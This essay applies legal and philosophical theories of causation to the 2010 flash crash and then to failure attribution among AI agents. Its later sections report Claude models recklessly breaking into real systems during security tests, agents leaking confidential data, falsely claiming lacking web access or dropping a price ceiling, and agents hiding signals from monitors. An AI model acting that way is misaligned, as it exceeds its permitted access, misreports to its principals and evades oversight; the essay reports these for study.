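Courts usually start with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when there were more causes than the harm required. Suppose two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire would have destroyed the lodge alone, so neither camper counts as a cause under the test. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, quote this example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs. The Restatement counts both campers as causes.

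The but-for test also fails when one cause produces the harm before another would have. If the first fire destroys the lodge an hour before the second arrives, the first camper can truthfully claim that the lodge would have burned anyway. Some lawyers try to rescue the test by describing the harm in more detail, for example as "destruction by two fires". Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this builds the answer into the description. By the same method, a victim's hat becomes a cause of "an injury to a person wearing a hat". We would make the same mistake with the flash crash if we defined the outcome as the exact path of the E-mini price, because everyone who moved the price by even one tick would pass the but-for test. A fairer description is a fall of about 5 percent within minutes.

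*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes a broader test that Richard Wright proposed in 1985, building on work by the legal scholars Hart and Honoré and the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each campfire counts as a cause because, together with dry wood and wind, it was enough to burn the lodge without the other fire. Similarly, if three people lean on a parked car and send it down a mountain, and any two of them would have been enough, each person's push is a cause.

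The necessary-element test gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the answer into a number, the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before a given supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. A factor that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

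Ferey and Dehez prefer the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and that the harm happens as soon as enough of them are present. A contributor's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival is the one that brings about the harm. In symbols, for contributor i:

share of i = sum over all sets S that include i of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

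There are n contributors, and S is a set of s of them. The value v(S) is 1 if the members of S would have caused the harm by themselves and 0 if not.

In one of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond. The fish die once the pond contains more than 75 units. The first firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each. Only the first firm passes the but-for test, although its 50 units alone would not have killed the fish. The Shapley value assigns it two-thirds of the damage and the others a sixth each.

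Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley shares always add up to the whole, which makes them suitable for dividing a bill. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that the degree of responsibility is meant for comparing factors across different cases, and the Shapley value for comparing contributors within one case.

### An invented crash

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for 6 May. Suppose a market crashes when selling pressure reaches 10. A fund adds 6, a nervous market 3, protective shutdowns 3 and spoofing 1, for a total of 13. Each contributor is either fully present or absent.

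Only the fund passes the but-for test, because without it the pressure is only 7 and there is no crash. Removing either the nervous market or the shutdowns leaves the pressure at exactly 10, and removing the spoofing leaves it at 12, so the market still crashes.

All four contributors pass the necessary-element test. The fund and one other contributor reach at most 9, but the fund and any two others reach at least 10, so each of the four belongs to a sufficient combination that would fall short without it.

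The fund's degree of responsibility is 1 because it is already decisive. Without the shutdowns, the pressure would have been exactly 10, and both the nervous market and the spoofing would have been decisive. Each gets 1/2 because it takes only one change to make it decisive. The shutdowns also get 1/2, because they become decisive if the nervous market is absent.

The Shapley value is an average over the 24 orders in which the four contributors can arrive. The fund is decisive when it arrives third or last, because at least two others are already there. This happens in half of the orders, so the fund's share is half. The fund needs any two of the other three contributors, so those three are interchangeable and divide the other half equally.

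If the threshold rises from 10 to 11, the fund, the nervous market and the shutdowns still reach it together, with a total of 12, but no combination reaches it without all three. The spoofing therefore no longer makes a difference in any combination.

| Test | Fund (6) | Nervous market (3) | Shutdowns (3) | Spoofing (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold 10** | | | | |
| But-for cause | yes | no | no | no |
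| Necessary element of a sufficient set | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **Threshold 11** | | | | |
| But-for cause | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Changing the threshold took the spoofer from an equal share with the shutdowns, which added three times as much pressure, to no share, even though nobody in the example behaved differently. Other thresholds give stranger results. The spoofer's share is a sixth again at 7, where no contributor passes the but-for test. It is zero at 8 or 9, and a quarter at 13, where the crash needs all four contributors.

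Researchers have estimated how much selling pressure the fund and the spoofing orders added on 6 May. Nobody has measured how much the market could absorb before crashing, and that limit probably changed from second to second as bids disappeared. People who agree on every trade that day can therefore still disagree about who caused the crash.

### How the model changes the answer

Causation and responsibility can also depend on whether an action is treated as all-or-nothing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes an election in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support the winner. If the first voter has to cast all eight votes together, the second makes no difference and is not a cause. If the first can split the eight votes, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a different split would have made the three votes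 decisive.

The same thing happens in the invented crash at a threshold of 11. If the fund could have added 4 instead of 6, the total would have been 11 with the spoofing and 10 without it. That one change makes the spoofing decisive, so its degree of responsibility rises from 0 to 1/2. Lawyers have not settled whether to allow this. In the passage that Ferey and Dehez quote, the Restatement leaves it to future courts to decide whether a small contribution can be combined with only part of a larger one.

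Halpern himself calls the 1/(k + 1) formula "naive". He suggests that some cases may need different weights for different contributors, or a count of how many different changes would make a factor decisive. He also observes that disputes about causes are often disputes about the model.

A model of 6 May would have to account for contributors that trigger one another. In the invented crash, the shutdowns happen whether or not the fund sells, but on 6 May many firms stopped trading because prices were falling, and the fund's sales had helped to lower them. With a threshold of 7, the fund's share is one half if the shutdowns are independent of its sales. If the shutdowns happen only when the fund sells, the crash can't happen without the fund, and its share rises to three quarters.

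Feedback loops are harder still to handle, because Chockler and Halpern's definitions assume that causes run in one direction, whereas the selling program and the fast traders each prompted more trading by the other. A modeller could remove the loop by treating each minute's sales as a separate event, since sales in one minute affect only later ones. Each minute's sales would then have their own degree of responsibility, but there is no obvious way to combine these degrees into one figure for the fund.

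When an event causes two separate harms, the Shapley value gives the same result whether an investigator divides them together or divides each one and adds up the shares. Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with polluters who damage two fish farms. On 6 May, the fall in the E-mini and the disorder in individual stocks had partly different causes, so an investigator could simplify the problem by dividing them separately. Late data from the New York Stock Exchange and one-cent quotes would then count only towards the disorder in individual stocks.

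### Separating cause from fault

Even exact shares of causation would not show who did wrong. Wright and Puppe complain that lawyers have long used phrases such as "legal cause" for two different questions, whether an act helped to produce a harm and whether the person should answer for it. The American Law Institute's Restatement mixed the two for 75 years, until its third version separated "factual causation" from "scope of liability".

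Ordinary speech also mixes causation and responsibility. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal accident. People may call the belt a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law requires, but they blame the accident if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force. The belt broke in both cases, so the judgment depends on whether someone violated a norm. This may help explain why Sarao's illegal orders attracted so much attention relative to their estimated size.

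One way to bring in foreseeability is Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which depends on what a person believed before acting:

degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Chockler and Halpern's "Responsibility and Blame" illustrates the difference between the two with ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

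Suppose a fund manager thinks there is one chance in 100 that the market is fragile enough for a large sale to be decisive. The manager's degree of blame for a crash is then 0.01. If a competent manager would have put the chance at one in ten, a court could use that estimate instead, making the degree of blame 0.1. Chockler and Halpern allow for both versions because legal judgments sometimes depend on what people knew and sometimes on what they should have known. The difference between the two figures is a rough measure of negligence.

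Chockler and Halpern's measure requires probabilities that nobody can estimate with any confidence for 6 May. They also deliberately leave out intentions, so the measure misses the worst part of Sarao's conduct, his intent to deceive other traders.

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted Shapley value matches the Restatement's procedure of dividing damage first by causation and then by responsibility. However, a contributor that is never decisive has a share of zero whatever its weight. With a threshold of 11, the invented spoofer would therefore pay nothing towards the crash however badly he had behaved, and a court would have to punish the deception separately. The nervous market has a share at every threshold from 7 to 13, but there is nobody who could be made to pay it.

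Wright and Puppe describe another limit on liability, which depends on whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct wrong. For the fund, it largely did. Selling without a speed limit is careless because it can drive down the price, and the crash was an extreme case of that. The link between risk and harm is weaker for Sarao. Spoofing is wrong mainly because it makes others trade at false prices, and buyers suddenly leaving the whole market is a much broader harm. A prosecutor could reply, however, that the scheme worked by frightening buyers away.

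### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, but he later applied the idea to oil spills and the financial crisis that began in 2007.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He thinks people in large organisations escape responsibility too easily because others accept weak excuses from them.

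One such excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and then nobody is responsible. Many firms that stopped trading on 6 May could have used this excuse, because the order books would probably have emptied even if one of them had stayed. By Thompson's reasoning, such a firm is still one of the causes. Its better defence is that it had good reason to stop when it could not trust its data.

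Ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence. An executive is responsible for a subordinate's mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely, even if the executive did not foresee that exact one. This standard counts much more against the fund, whose program had no limit on how fast it sold, than against the fast traders, whose rules did little harm on ordinary days.

Even after rejecting the bad excuses, Thompson finds that the mistakes people made, added together, seem too small for the damage that followed. In the flash crash, one missing speed limit, one trader's false orders and a number of overcautious shutdown rules don't seem to add up to a collapse in which some shares traded at a cent.

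Investigators can respond badly to such a shortfall by naming too many culprits or by naming none. The commission on the 2007 financial crisis named so many that its dissenting members complained, "When everything is important, nothing is." The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. Thompson objects that reformers could not tell from its findings which roles to change, because it listed failures such as information that "was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it. An account of 6 May that reports only that liquidity disappeared has the same defect.

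### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher and programmer Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people can be responsible only for what they control. The operator of a machine is responsible for what it does if it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it has a fault. But a machine that learns from experience may do something that neither of them could have predicted, and he argues that nobody then has enough control to be justly held responsible.

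One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so they are not ordinary defects.

The fund's selling program followed a fixed rule that its operator could have read in a minute, and it did what the rule required. By Matthias's own principle, the operator is responsible for what it did. The same applies to anyone who uses a stop-loss order or a rule that stops trading when two data feeds disagree.

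Each program was predictable, but no one could control what happened when they interacted. The essay *Responsibility Gaps* defines such a gap broadly, as a mismatch between the responsibility that theories can assign to people and the amount that our intuitions demand. By this definition, the flash crash left a gap, the same shortfall that Thompson found in organisations. Machine learning can produce this gap, and so can fixed-rule programs owned by many firms.

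Matthias considers such a gap tolerable in some accidents. He notes that when nobody is at fault, society may spread the cost through taxes or insurance. Little of that happened on 6 May, because investors whose trades the exchanges did not cancel bore their losses alone.

His later comments emphasize power more than prediction. The Irish Times' *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". On this view, some gaps persist because the people and companies that could close them have little reason to do so.

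### Who answers for the rules of the market

Thompson looks beyond the people who took part in a failure to those who could have changed the structure that allowed it. People who had the knowledge and power to fix a dangerous arrangement but did not can be responsible even for large-scale harm. This approach suits a market well because no trading firm could set the rules under which its program interacted with others, but exchanges and regulators could.

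Exchanges and regulators were also best placed to find out how fragile the market was because, unlike the trading firms, they could identify who was behind each E-mini trade. If attribution depends on a threshold that nobody has measured, the duty to estimate it falls most naturally on them.

The case against those who designed the rules is strongest for individual shares. Stock exchanges accepted one-cent quotes, which was an obvious weakness. The SEC had received warnings about fast crashes, and it had the power to act, since it approved trial pauses the month after the crash. Under Thompson's standard, the SEC could be responsible without having foreseen the exact sequence of events on 6 May.

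Blaming regulators for not acting on warnings risks hindsight bias, because they receive many warnings and most of the dangers never materialise. Acting on a warning can also do harm, as it did in August 2015, when the new pauses made trading worse in some funds. The case for blame is weaker still in the futures market, because the Chicago exchange had built a safeguard that probably stopped the plunge.

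Blaming the designers can also bring back the problem of many hands. Exchanges and regulators built up the market's rules over decades, and many of the people who wrote them had left by 2010. Thompson concedes this and therefore puts more weight on assigning responsibility in advance. He wants organisations to name people who must watch for dangerous structures and either change them or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear whom to hold responsible, even if many others contributed to the next disaster.

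He asks that these overseers be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two conflict, because the people who understand an industry best usually come from it. He also warns against giving one body conflicting tasks. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the main US agency overseeing drilling had to both promote and regulate the industry. An exchange has a similar conflict, since it earns fees from trading and also decides when trading must stop.

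Several agencies oversaw drilling, and none had authority over all of it. Oversight was similarly divided in the flash crash, which spread from futures, regulated by the CFTC, to shares, regulated by the SEC. Someone responsible for only one of these markets could have done the job well and still missed the link between them. Thompson accepts that parallel overseers can work if rules require them to consult regularly and settle which takes priority in a conflict.

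### Whether a system accident excuses everyone

Someone may still be responsible for the crash even if it needed several contributors and nobody could foresee how they would combine. Clearfield and Weatherall do not deny this in their Nautilus article, but they call the search for the real cause a mistake. They argue that if one large order or one manipulator could move the market by 5 percent, such falls would be much more frequent.

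This is a good argument that neither the fund nor Sarao could have caused the crash alone, but it does not show that neither was a cause. In the invented crash, the fund's 6 units are never enough by themselves, yet at a threshold of 10 the fund is the only contributor whose removal would prevent the crash.

Clearfield and Weatherall also suggest that something else could have set off the crash. That may be true, but even if another seller would have brought down the market later that afternoon, the fund's order would still be a cause of the crash that happened, as in the case of the two fires that arrive an hour apart. Their point is stronger when applied to prevention, because removing one trigger does little good if the market remains just as fragile.

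Most people involved have a good excuse for the crash as a whole, because they could not have foreseen it. A fast trader whose program followed its normal rules, or a firm that withdrew from the market because its data looked wrong, bears little responsibility, and even Sarao could not have foreseen the whole collapse.

The excuse does not extend to smaller failures that people could foresee. Thompson recommends being as precise about what people are responsible for as about who they are. Waddell & Reed can answer for a program without a speed limit, Sarao for deceiving other traders, and the share exchanges for accepting one-cent quotes. None of these charges depends on the unmeasured threshold. (This is not the trick that Wright and Puppe criticise, because it replaces the crash with a different and smaller wrong instead of redescribing the crash to fit a suspect.)

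Before 6 May 2010, a fund manager could argue that trading volume had always been a reasonable guide to how much the market could absorb, and an exchange could argue that nobody had ever traded a large company's shares at a cent. After that day, anyone who ran the same program or kept the same rule knew what it could lead to, and could no longer plead ignorance.

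## What the crash teaches about failures among AI agents

AI researchers now cite the flash crash as a warning about AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. People increasingly run these agents in groups, which can fail in ways that no agent's owner intended. The crash is a good precedent for only some of these groups.

### How AI researchers describe the crash

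*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the crash as its main historical example of "destabilising dynamics", in which agents that react to one another become unpredictable as a group. It describes trading programs that entered an unexpected feedback loop. According to the paper, speed distinguishes a flash crash from other feedback loops, because competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them.

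The evidence supports the feedback loop, since the fund's selling program sped up when fast traders resold the contracts they had bought from it. The details of the short case study are less reliable. Its estimate that the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes is roughly the right size, because US shares were worth about $15 trillion and the E-mini's low was 7.6 percent below its 2:00 p.m. level. But most of this value came back within half an hour.

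Hammond and colleagues also say that high-frequency traders caused trading volume to jump to almost eight times the previous day's. The account records suggest otherwise, because those traders' share of E-mini volume was smaller on 6 May than on the three previous days. Their case study cites the 2017 paper by Kirilenko and colleagues for the view that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash without causing it, but that wording comes from the 2014 version.

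The case study has more omissions than errors. It doesn't mention the fund's selling program, Sarao, or the firms that shut down their trading programs, so a reader could easily conclude that fast traders alone caused the crash. The shutdowns may be the most useful part for people who design AI agents, because they show that safeguards can make a failure worse.

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues adapt the same account but point out that the programs of 2010 were algorithms, not AI agents. Their central claim is that security is "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The fast traders and the firms that paused are fair examples, but the selling program is not, because anyone who read its one-line rule could have seen that it had no speed limit.

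*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control over AI. It attributes the crash to a large order and to fast traders whose selling made the fall worse. This explains part of the fall in the E-mini but not why some shares traded at a cent. The crash is also a loose precedent for a gradual loss of control, because it was sudden and most prices recovered the same afternoon.

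Wang and Saxena's account fits the evidence better. They call the crash a cascade in which participants "behaved correctly given their inputs" and together amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. This account is compatible with Sarao's role, since his false orders were among the inputs, but it understates the fund's responsibility.

All these summaries apply the crash to AI agents in general, but groups of agents differ in who controls them. One developer may build a team of agents for a single task, with one agent searching the web, another writing code and a third checking the result. Agents with different owners may also meet in a market or on a network, each with its own instructions and private information. The crash resembles the second case, since nobody controlled all the trading programs or could read all their rules. However, most research on locating failures has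 studied teams built by one developer.

### Finding the error in one developer's team

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developer needs to know what to fix. Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused the failure, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failed attempts by 127 agent systems to answer practical questions. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed.

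Each log has a label for the responsible agent and for the "decisive error". Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Agent i's mistake at step t is decisive if:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest is the decisive error. Suppose one agent copies the wrong year from a website at step 3, another uses that year in a calculation at step 7, and a third reports the result at step 9. The decisive error is the copying mistake at step 3, although the failure doesn't become visible until step 9.

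Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or nearly half an hour per log. They judged what a correction would have changed without rerunning the agents. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of the labels, and the three discussed those cases until they agreed. In many logs several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the labelled errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log they judged to contain the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent that made the error and 14.2 percent for identifying the step. On the Magentic-One logs, no method found the right step more than 8.77 percent of the time.

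Results have improved a great deal since then:

| Study | Approach | Right step, algorithm-built teams | Right step, Magentic-One | Right agent, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Prompting; best of five recent commercial models in each column | 52.4% | 39.3% | 82.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | Tracing how errors spread | 50.0% | 32.8% | 74.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | Classifier trained on a model's internal activity | 45.4% | 33.3% | |
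| Luo and colleagues | Following handoffs between agents, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 29.3% | 62.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | The same, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% | 65.5% |

These figures are not fully comparable. In *CoLFA* (2026), Luo, Ling and Fang gave their models the correct answer to each question. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Liao, Zhai and colleagues did not, which is closer to how developers have to work once a system is in use. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), by Zheng, Wu and colleagues, appears to have used only 28 Magentic-One logs, judging from its percentages, so 39.3 percent means 11 correct answers.

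The choice of benchmark matters even more. In *ReCast* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues report that their method found the right step in 91.4 percent of logs on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other logs from the same benchmark. But a random guess was right about a quarter of the time on those logs. LongRCA is much harder, with logs that average 156 steps. Luo and colleagues found the exact step in 23.6 percent of them and came within five steps in 36.2 percent.

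Part of the difficulty may be that a model's answers leave out information present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, and the classifier picked the right step in 47.6 percent of the logs from algorithm-built teams. When asked directly, the model was right at most 14.3 percent of the time.

Developers also want to know what kind of failure occurred. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures into 14 types after a close analysis of 150 logs, and applied the types to more than 1,600 logs from seven software frameworks. The types belong to three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

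- **System design issues:** an agent violates the specification of its task or role, or has no condition that tells it when to stop.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** agents ignore one another's input, restart the conversation or drift away from the task.
- **Task verification:** nobody checks the result, or the check is incomplete or wrong.

Parts of the 6 May crash fit these categories. The selling program lacked a rule for when to slow down, and the firms' comparison of two price feeds was a faulty check. The fast traders are harder to place, because the categories assume a shared task that agents can drift away from, and the traders had no shared task. But the crash does fit a broader argument from Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better AI models will not be enough because a badly structured organisation can fail even when its members are highly capable.

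### When no single step was wrong

The definition of a decisive error assumes that somebody made a mistake and that a correct action was available. It works well for the wrong year at step 3, but is less clear if the agent doing the calculation also makes an unrelated arithmetic error at step 7.

Zhang and colleagues assume that once a mistake is corrected, the later steps go right too. Under that assumption, step 3 is decisive because correcting it also removes the arithmetic error. Liao and colleagues instead rerun the steps that follow the correction. If the arithmetic error would happen anyway, correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong answer, so neither is decisive. The but-for test fails in the same way when two campfires merge. Both papers use the Who&When labels, so a method can lose points for correctly following its own definition when that definition disagrees with the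 labels.

Experts also disagree about what the correct action would have been. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three specialists reviewed 289 logs and marked every step that had helped to cause a failure, without having to agree. They disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one illustration, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first blames a different step from one who accepts writing code first. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them. It reports that language models do much better under this standard, and attributes the earlier low scores largely to the demand for a single answer.

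Their objection is convincing where several strategies could have worked, but some attributions are still better than others. If all three experts mark the same step, a developer should start there.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the step whose correction would have prevented the failure from the earliest step at which something went wrong. On 6 May, liquidity in the E-mini was thinning well before the fund began to sell, but correcting the sale would more plausibly have prevented the crash.

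A feedback loop is the hardest case, because each step can be reasonable. Suppose several agents request pages from a slow website and retry any request that takes more than ten seconds. A coordinating agent adds another searcher whenever progress slows. The retries slow the website further, which leads to more retries and more searchers, until the team runs out of time. The log contains hundreds of requests, and cancelling any one of them would not have saved the run.

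Loops of repeated, fruitless work are common enough in the Who&When logs to affect the scores. Liao and colleagues search for these loops separately from errors that spread from step to step. Their accuracy on the algorithm-built teams dropped from 50.0 to 33.3 percent without the loop search. Their method still has to choose one step, usually the earliest that started or sustained the loop. In the website example, it might choose the step where the coordinator first added a searcher, although that was a sensible response to slow progress at the time.

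Applied to the flash crash, the same approach would probably choose the launch of the fund's program at 2:32. That choice would usefully point to the missing speed limit, but not to the delayed price data, the one-cent quotes or the firms' rules for shutting down.

A developer who controls the whole team can avoid much of this problem by rerunning the task with different changes and keeping those that prevent the failure most reliably, without deciding which agent was to blame. In the website example, longer waits between repeated requests or a limit on the number of searchers would help. Studying successful runs also helps. *MASIF* (2026) examines errors that did not decide the outcome, in both successful and failed runs, to see how a team absorbs some errors and passes on others. Comparing 6 May with ordinary days was valuable for the same reason.

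Looking for one decisive error can also hide a second cause that needs fixing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for pursuing their tasks recklessly and discounting evidence that the systems were real. These were not failures among several agents, but a report that named only the misconfiguration or only the models' recklessness would have left the other problem in place.

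### Agents that work for different owners

A developer can't rerun a failure with changes to somebody else's agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studies this situation in more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent worked on a separate simulated computer with its own documents, passwords and instructions, and could reach the others only by sending messages. In some scenarios the agents cooperated, for example to prepare a legal document from files that several of them held. In others they had opposing interests, as in auctions, car sales and contract negotiations.

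The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In one example, an agent claimed to have no web access because its browser was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a short script. When one agent makes such a false claim, the others tend to accept it and stop trying. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a group is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the system itself checks claims.

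Many trading firms in 2010 checked their data by comparing two price feeds and left the market when the feeds disagreed. Telling AI agents to stop whenever they can't confirm a claim could therefore reproduce the reliability paradox of 6 May, in which precautions that protected each firm emptied the market. An agent that asks again, or reduces the size of its trades while it checks, would do less harm to other agents.

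Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that a good overall result can hide bad conduct, as when an agent delivers a correct document but leaked confidential information to get it. They recommend judging each agent separately, by whether it served the interests of the person or organisation it works for. A market needs a further standard, because the firms that paused trading on 6 May may have served their owners perfectly while harming the market as a whole.

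Experiments with AI agents in markets are still at an early stage. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If real agents behave like this, businesses will have a reason to compete on response time, much as trading firms did before 2010.

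Most scenarios in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study had two to five agents, but some failures, such as collusion among buyers, appeared only in larger groups. Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes had hundreds of agents, though the agents' behaviour came from a small set of measured answers. No experiment has yet combined hundreds of independently owned agents, live decisions by AI models and a shortage of buyers that the researchers did not impose, so the likelihood of a flash crash among such agents is unknown.

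### What better records would show

The 2010 investigators could identify the accounts behind every E-mini trade, but they needed months to explain the crash and did not mention Sarao. Their records did not include the programs' code or the firms' private limits.

Records of share trading were worse, because many exchanges and brokers each held a part of them. The SEC proposed a remedy within three weeks of the crash and adopted it in 2012 as Rule 613, which created the consolidated audit trail. For each order in US-listed shares and options, exchanges and brokers must report its arrival, every change, and its cancellation or execution to a single database, with a code that identifies the customer. With such a database, investigators could have seen which firms withdrew their bids for Accenture and when.

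The audit trail does not include futures, so anyone investigating a similar crash would still have to combine it with futures records from Chicago. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 also allowed brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, several times longer than SPY orders usually took to respond to the E-mini on 6 May. Brokers' records could therefore show a response before the event that prompted it, although exchanges' clocks have to be much more accurate.

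Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 addresses another gap in the records by making firms mark the orders an algorithm generates and identify the algorithm. The European Union has required similar tags since 2018. With tags, an investigator can separate two programs that trade through the same account, such as a market maker and an arbitrage program. But a tag doesn't show a program's limits, and a program that has paused sends no orders to tag. Tags would therefore have helped investigators more with the trading in the E-mini than with the missing bids for individual shares.

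*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) similarly suggests giving AI agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and keeping logs of what they do. Chin lists greater visibility among the measures for managing risks from autonomous AI, and also recommends mapping which agents interact. An owner can run thousands of copies of an agent, so an identifier would need to distinguish the copies as well as name the owner. It should also record the underlying model and its version, which would show whether agents with different owners were likely to make the same mistake.

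Agents also need to record whose instructions they are following. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that this information can get lost when one agent hands work to another, and that the instruction itself can change, for example when an agent drops a price ceiling. A log of the final purchase would then include the buyer but not who authorised the price.

An agent's messages alone can't establish whether it lied. In one legal scenario, an agent reported that it had not received an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that held the file. Someone who saw only that statement could not tell whether it was an honest error or deception. The researchers could, because they had recorded what happened inside each agent's simulated computer. But gaps in those recordings sometimes made an honest agent appear to have invented something.

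Competing companies are unlikely to share such detailed logs, and a law firm may not be allowed to. A workable compromise might be to let each owner keep the private part of its log but give investigators the right to read it after a serious failure. With that right, investigators might have settled the dispute over how much late data mattered on 6 May.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that AI agents could hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, which would make their coordination hard to detect even with complete logs. An agent's log may also include its written reasoning, which no trading program of 2010 produced. But Zheng and colleagues found that a model's answer can leave out information that its internal activity contains, so investigators should treat written reasoning as evidence and not as a full explanation.

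Records also show only what happened, so an investigator needs a way to rerun events, or a convincing model of them, to decide whether a different action would have prevented the failure. Experts who had the complete log of a single small team still disagreed about which step was to blame. Investigators of a market would have far more steps to consider. They also would not know how much selling the market could have absorbed, and but-for tests and Shapley shares both depend on that figure.

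### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the trading programs of 2010, AI agents can ask one another for information, such as how much a fund still has to sell, and this could prevent some misunderstandings. In the contract negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, the agents that succeeded compared their terms line by line before filing them. But agents mostly contacted others only when their instructions pointed to something another agent held. Communication also makes collusion easier, and an owner may want an agent to withhold information, since a fund that announced a sale of 75,000 contracts would encourage others to sell first.

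AI agents can also change their strategies in response to one another. Hammond and colleagues distinguish systems in which only the agents' actions change from those in which their strategies change too. During the crash, the fund's 9 percent rule stayed the same all afternoon, and the fast traders' rules appear to have changed little. The outcome is harder to predict when agents learn. A simple learning method that reliably finds the best strategy for one agent acting alone can cycle through strategies without settling on one when several agents use it against each other.

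Failures are harder to attribute when the agents involved learn. Investigators learned a great deal from comparing 6 May with the three days before it. If agents had been adapting to one another all week, those days would have been a poorer baseline. Rerunning the failure would also be less informative if the agents had since learned from it, unless somebody had saved their earlier versions.

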